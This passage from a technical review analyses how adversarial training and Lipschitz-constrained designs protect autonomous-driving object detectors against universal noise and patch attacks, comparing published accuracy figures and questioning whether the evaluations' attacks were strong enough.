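| | Noise, 10/255 | 53.24 | 32.15 | 53.24 | 53.07 |
| KITTI, cars and pedestrians | Ordinary | 50.93 | 4.36 | 34.49 | 4.43 |
| | Patches | 50.86 | 44.18 | 23.88 | 14.83 |
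| | Noise, 5/255 | 41.95 | 27.90 | 41.95 | 41.35 |
| | Noise, 10/255 | 38.50 | 25.76 | 38.49 | 38.49 |
| nuScenes, cars only | Ordinary | 73.20 | 6.20 | 9.03 | 0.15 |
| | Patches | 74.04 | 61.89 | 27.71 | 27.65 |
| | Noise, 5/255 | 72.24 | 3.51 | 71.85 | 68.19 |
| nuScenes, cars and pedestrians | Ordinary | 27.55 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| | Patches | 28.69 | 17.95 | 7.02 | 0.53 |
| | Noise, 5/255 | 27.10 | 12.83 | 25.78 | 20.69 |

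### Under the attack used in training

Noise training protects very well against new universal noise of the same size. The car-only nuScenes detector scores 71.85% under attack, which is 98% of the undefended detector's clean score. The same calculation for all four detectors gives these shares of the undefended clean score:

| Detector | Noise of 5/255: undefended | Noise of 5/255: noise-trained | Patch: undefended | Patch: patch-trained |
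|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars only | 46% | 82% | 18% | 70% |
| KITTI, cars and pedestrians | 68% | 82% | 9% | 87% |
| nuScenes, cars only | 12% | 98% | 8% | 85% |
| nuScenes, cars and pedestrians | 3% | 94% | 4% | 65% |

Under noise of 5/255, every noise-trained detector keeps at least 95% of its own clean score. But the car-only KITTI detector then scores 13.3 points below the undefended detector's clean score, and 12 of those points come from its lower accuracy on clean images.

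Patches are harder to defend against than noise. A new universal patch still lowers the accuracy of the patch-trained detectors by 7 to 14 points, while new noise of 5/255 lowers that of the noise-trained ones by at most 1.3. This is probably because a patch can change each pixel without limit and so produce much stronger features.

### The cost on clean images

Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude that the trained networks show "only a slight drop in performance on clean data". This is true for nuScenes, where noise training lowers the score by a point or less and patch training raises it by about a point. The increase may come from the patches adding variety to the training data, or from chance, since there is only one training run per detector.

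On clean KITTI images, noise training lowers the car-only detector's AP from 74.82% to 62.77% and the two-class detector's mAP from 50.93% to 41.95%, a loss of about a sixth in each case. Adding the three earlier frames raised clean accuracy by at most about three points in the matched tests by Weber and colleagues. A detector that combined earlier frames with noise training would therefore score well below an ordinary single-frame detector on clean images.

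The mAP may also hide which class loses accuracy. The two-class KITTI detector's APs for cars and pedestrians add up to 101.9% before noise training and 83.9% after it. If the whole loss fell on pedestrians, their AP would drop from 28.65% to 10.7%. Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't report the two classes separately for the trained detectors.

The results may differ between the datasets because nuScenes has 14 times as many training sequences. A detector that has to find cars under constantly changing noise has more to learn from each sequence. The nuScenes result is the more surprising one, because adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, seven-step training lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy by eight points.

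The car-only KITTI detector loses more clean AP when trained with noise of 10/255. Its AP falls to 53.24%, a loss of 29%, which Pavlitskaya and colleagues attribute to the larger perturbations. In their tests, the larger budget doesn't improve robustness over the smaller one. Under noise of 10/255, the detector trained with the smaller budget scores 61.75%, while the one trained with 10/255 scores 53.07%. The smaller budget also gives the better score under patches, and the two-class detectors show the same pattern. Stronger training might still help against per-input attacks, but they don't report such a test for these detectors.

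### Against the other kind of attack

Adversarial training against noise also makes three of the four detectors more accurate under patch attacks. It raises the car-only KITTI detector's AP under a patch from 13.62% to 42.82%, and the two-class detectors improve by 24 points on KITTI and 12 on nuScenes.

The exception is the car-only nuScenes detector. It resists noise better than any other detector, but a universal patch lowers its AP to 3.51%, below the 6.20% of the undefended detector. Both scores are too low to conclude that the training did harm, but it clearly gave no protection. Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't comment on this result. It could be an accident of one training run, and repeating the training from other starting weights would test that.

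The effect of patch training on robustness to noise depends on the noise budget. Under noise of 5/255, the patch-trained KITTI detectors score about 24%, some ten points below the undefended ones. At 10/255 they score much higher than the undefended ones, with 23.07% against 2.08% for cars only. It would be odd for patch training to make a detector more sensitive to weak noise but less sensitive to strong noise, so one of the attacks at 5/255 was probably weaker than it could have been. A better pattern against the undefended KITTI detector would lower its 34.73%, and the apparent harm from patch training would shrink or disappear.

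An attacker who can use either noise or a patch would choose whichever works better. The next table therefore gives each detector's lowest score across the three universal attacks.

| Detector | Ordinary | Trained on patches | Trained on noise, 5/255 | Trained on noise, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars only | 2.08 | 23.07 | 42.82 | 32.15 |
| KITTI, cars and pedestrians | 4.36 | 14.83 | 27.90 | 25.76 |
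| nuScenes, cars only | 0.15 | 27.65 | 3.51 | – |
| nuScenes, cars and pedestrians | 0.16 | 0.53 | 12.83 | – |

Even with the best training method for each detector, the lowest score is only 38% to 57% of the undefended clean score. This is a large improvement over almost nothing, but much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the trained model withstands the studied attacks with an accuracy comparable to that of an unattacked model. That is true on nuScenes when the detector is trained on noise and attacked with noise. No detector in the study comes close to that accuracy against both noise and patches, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues didn't train one on both.

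These minimum scores still overstate robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends taking the most damaging attack separately for each input. A patch may hide the cars in one sequence while noise hides them in another, so an attacker who could switch between the two would lower the scores further.

### One sequence attacked on its own

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tested the trained detectors against per-input attacks. They computed perturbations for a single nuScenes sequence in 1,000 steps, against two-class detectors with and without adversarial training. Noise of 5/255 removed every detection, including those of the noise-trained detector. A patch did less damage to a trained detector, which still found several cars, but the paper concludes that the trained models remain vulnerable to both per-input noise and per-input patches.

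One sequence is too few to measure accuracy, but the noise result does reveal a limit of the training. The detector trained on this kind of noise, but computed in five steps instead of 1,000. Five steps evidently don't find the worst noise for this sequence, so the training did not limit the worst-case loss. Per-input training alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector resists universal noise, and the experiments have to show that it does.

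Pavlitskaya and colleagues point out that universal attacks are far more feasible in real traffic, unless the attacker knows the scene, such as a particular junction, in advance.

### Whether the universal attacks were strong enough

A detector can score well under attack because no harmful pattern exists within the budget, or because the attack failed to find one. The second explanation may apply to some of the scores above. Every noise pattern allowed at a budget of 5/255 is also allowed at 10/255, so the best attack at the larger budget does at least as much damage. Yet the noise-trained car-only KITTI detector scores slightly higher at 10/255 (61.75%) than at 5/255 (61.52%). According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an attack that succeeds less often with a larger budget is probably flawed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examines defences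 that only make gradients useless to the attacker, states that a much larger budget should do clearly more damage.

The rise of 0.23 points is too small to prove much. The attack lowers the empty-label loss on the training sequences, whereas the score is an AP on other sequences, and the two needn't move together exactly. Two other results are stranger:

- The noise-trained two-class KITTI detector has an mAP of 41.95% both without an attack and under noise of 5/255. Pavlitskaya and colleagues show the noise computed for this detector, which has a visible structure when amplified, so the attack did change the pixels. It is surprising that this didn't move the score on 3,754 sequences even in the second decimal.
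- The patch-trained car-only nuScenes detector loses 46 points to noise of 5/255 and then almost nothing more when the budget doubles, going from 27.71% to 27.65%. This detector has clearly not learned to ignore noise, and the undefended one falls to 0.15% at the larger budget.

There are also good reasons to think the robustness is real. On nuScenes, doubling the budget lowers the noise-trained detectors' scores from 71.85% to 68.19% and from 25.78% to 20.69%, as expected if the attack works and the detectors are robust. Resistance to universal noise is also fairly common after per-input training. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Shafahi and colleagues lost only about one point to universal noise, and on Cityscapes a universal attack needed almost six times the budget of a per-image attack. If a similar ratio held here, a detector could fail against per-input noise of 5/255 and still withstand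 universal noise of 10/255.

Evaluators have several standard checks for telling the two cases apart:

| Check | Sign of a weak attack | Reported for the trained detectors |
|---|---|---|
| New perturbations for the trained weights | Only these succeed, and old ones fail | Yes |
| Larger budget | The score hardly falls | Yes, with mixed results |
| An attack unlike the one in training | It does far more damage | Yes, patches and noise |
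| Per-input attack | The universal attack does more damage | One sequence |
| Twice as many steps | The score keeps falling | No |
| Several random starts | The best start does far more damage | No |
| Transfer from another detector | Borrowed noise does more damage | No |
| Random noise of the same size | It does more damage | No |
| No limit on the budget | The detector still finds objects | No |

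The number of steps is perhaps the least worrying gap, because 100 epochs on KITTI with four sequences per batch would already update the noise about 92,000 times. The step size and the starting point may matter more. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that attacking each input from several random starting points can raise the success rate by 10% or more, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends at least ten starting points. For a universal attack, each restart takes another 100 epochs, but KITTI is small enough that a few restarts are feasible.

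A transfer test would have taken hardly any computation. Pavlitskaya and colleagues could have added the noise they computed for the undefended car-only KITTI detector to the noise-trained detector's input images and run the validation once. A score well below 61.75% would have shown that more damaging noise existed than their new attack had produced.

Similar networks make good sources for such a test. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked image detectors on driving images from BDD100k with per-input noise of 16/255. Noise computed for one detector lowered that detector's mAP from 30.2% to 0.18%. The same noise lowered the mAP of another detector with the same backbone (the part that extracts image features) from 28.7% to 2.2%, but lowered that of a detector with a very different backbone only from 31.8% to 17.0%. The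 adversarially trained and undefended temporal feature networks share their whole design, but adversarial training changes what a network responds to, so noise might transfer less well between them than between two ordinary networks.

Passing every check for obscured gradients wouldn't prove that a defence is robust either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five usual signs of obscured gradients, but still fails against an attack designed for its randomness. The 1,000-step attack on the temporal feature networks succeeded, so adversarial training has at least not made their gradients useless everywhere. On this evidence, the scores on nuScenes under universal noise are fairly credible, while those on KITTI are best read as upper limits until someone attacks the detectors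 again.

### Training on patches and noise together

Li and colleagues' *PBCAT* combines the two training attacks for image detectors. During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch near its centre, which covers 16% of the bounding box if the box is square. The method divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half where the gradient is largest, since changes there affect the detector most. Patch pixels can change by up to 64/255, and faint noise of up to 4/255 covers the rest of the image. The paper scores detections using the 50% overlap rule (AP50).

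The detectors were trained on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then tested on detecting people. AdvPatch places a single printed-style patch on each person, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a person's clothing with patterns. The table gives the AP50, in percent, of Faster R-CNN, a common image detector.

| Perturbations in training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
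| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Noise only (an earlier method) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected parts of patches, and noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Adding noise to the patches more than doubles the score under AdvPatch. Training with patches alone does not help here, although it worked quite well for the temporal feature networks. One likely reason is that Pavlitskaya and colleagues attacked their patch-trained detectors with the same kind of patch as in training, whereas AdvPatch differs from PBCAT's training patches in size, position and range of colours. Li and colleagues argue that the noise keeps the detector from specialising in one kind of patch. Enlarging the patches was no substitute. When they doubled the side length, the score under AdvPatch fell from 78.3% to 63.4%, perhaps because such large patches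 erase too much of the object.

Adversarial training only slightly lowers the detector's AP50 on clean photographs of people, to 95.4% from 96.2% with ordinary training. Li and colleagues used adaptive attacks, computed with full access to the defended detector's gradients. Under these conditions, none of ten other kinds of defence, most of which try to remove the patch or dampen its effect, scored above 6% against AdvTexture.

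In tests on two more image detectors, FCOS and DN-DETR, the benefit of adversarial training depended on the attack. On MS-COCO, Li and colleagues ran PGDPatch, a per-input attack that takes 200 steps to compute a new patch for each object.

| Detector | Attack | Ordinary training | Noise only | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | AdvPatch (universal) | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| FCOS | PGDPatch (per-input) | 17.6 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
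| DN-DETR | AdvPatch (universal) | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |
| DN-DETR | PGDPatch (per-input) | 7.3 | 32.0 | 32.7 |

Noise training lowers FCOS's score under a universal patch by 24 points, which makes it seem less likely that the noise-trained nuScenes detector failed under patches by chance. Noise training can evidently protect some detectors against patches but not others, so each detector has to be tested. PBCAT improves on noise training by about 30 points against the universal patch but by only about one point against per-input patches.

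Li and colleagues did not test any detector that fuses frames. They used video only to run the image detector Faster R-CNN on four recordings of people in adversarial clothing. After PBCAT training, it detected the people in most frames. Combining patches and noise in training is still the most obvious next experiment for the temporal feature network, since each of its trained versions has a weakness that the other kind of training might fix.

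### Limiting a detector's sensitivity by design

A defender can also build the network so that small changes to the input have small effects. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, do this for SSD, an image detector. A network *g* has a Lipschitz constant of at most *L* if, for every image *x* and perturbation δ,

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a layer that can double a change followed by one that can triple it may enlarge the change sixfold. Lébé and colleagues restrict the convolution layers so that none can enlarge a change at all. They leave the part that predicts the boxes' positions unrestricted, because it is unclear how well restricted networks can handle that task.

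On KITTI, the restricted detector has a clean mAP of 76.8%, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary SSD. Under a per-input attack on class predictions, the restricted detector scores 65.3% and the ordinary one 22.9%. Under an attack that makes objects vanish, they score 75.9% and 32.7% respectively. The three-point loss in clean accuracy is much smaller than the twelve points the car-only temporal feature network lost through noise training, but the attacks are also much weaker. Their perturbations are limited to a Euclidean length of 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 colour image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by only about 0.14/255. Noise that changes every value of such an image by 5/255 has a length of about 35.

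The approach combines fairly well with adversarial training. On PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 5, an adversarially trained SSD scored 38.4% under an attack that changes labels, while a version with a looser form of the restriction and the same training scored 53.7%. The restriction made the detector slightly worse against the two attacks used in training. Both detectors also lost a lot of accuracy on clean images, scoring 64.1% and 61.2% compared with 78.7% for an ordinary SSD.

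Lébé and colleagues didn't test a detector that fuses frames, which would be at a small disadvantage against universal noise. If the same δ is added to all four frames, the perturbation of the whole input has twice the L2 norm of δ, so the maximum output change given by the formula is also twice that for a single image.

### Retraining bird's-eye-view detectors

Research on adversarial training for driving networks with a memory is recent. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) presented a first method for end-to-end driving networks, whose modules have different training objectives. Two studies from 2026 retrain BEV detectors, including BEVFormer.

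In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a camouflage pattern that covers a whole car. They optimised it in a driving simulator, with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes, so that the features at the car's position on the map resemble those of an empty road. The pattern lowered the AP for the car from 61.8% to 19.1% on the large version of BEVFormer. Fine-tuning the detector on 500 simulated scenes with the camouflaged car raised the AP to 61.5%. A smaller version recovered less. Its AP rose from 28.5% to 47.9%, compared with 72.1% for a normally painted car.

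These scores probably overstate the protection. Training and testing used the same pattern, and Lyu and colleagues don't report computing a new pattern against the retrained weights. This resembles training on ready-made patches, which protected the nuScenes detector only partly against new ones. Another of their networks, which labels the cells of the map, scored higher on the camouflaged car after retraining (61.4%) than on the normal car before it (50.9%). It may have learned to recognise the pattern, or it may have benefited from more simulated images.

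*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the memory itself as the defence and tests it on nuScenes. Its add-on predicts the current BEV features from the previous ones and the car's own movement, then picks out the parts of the current features that fit the prediction. During training, the current images always contain a disturbance, such as one-step noise, PGD noise or fog, and the previous images sometimes do. The table shows the results for BEVFormer and Lift-Splat-Shoot (LSS), a network that marks vehicles on the map. LSS is scored by the percentage overlap between the marked and true areas.

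| Attack | LSS | LSS with add-on | BEVFormer (NDS) | BEVFormer with add-on (NDS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.03 | 33.31 | 51.8 | 53.3 |
| One step | 10.28 | 28.42 | 30.10 | 50.21 |
| PGD | 9.17 | 31.47 | 28.18 | 50.19 |

If these scores hold up, the add-on removes almost all of the damage to BEVFormer without any loss on clean images. But the results for LSS contain a well-known warning sign. PGD does more damage than a single-step attack to the ordinary network, but less to the network with the add-on, even with the same budgets. Because PGD takes up to 15 steps, it should do at least as much damage as a single step against the defended network. The pattern would make sense if the attacks targeted the network without its add-on, since PGD noise fits the network it was made for more closely. Zhuo and colleagues don't make clear which network the attacks targeted.

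The noise in these tests is also specific to each input, with budgets of 1/255 to 4/255, so the scores don't show how the add-on would handle a universal perturbation. Zhuo and colleagues ran LSS through 50 consecutive attacked frames, and its score stayed at about 31%. An attacker who knew about the add-on would also try to corrupt its predictions by backpropagating through the stored features, as Cui and colleagues did for BEVFormer.
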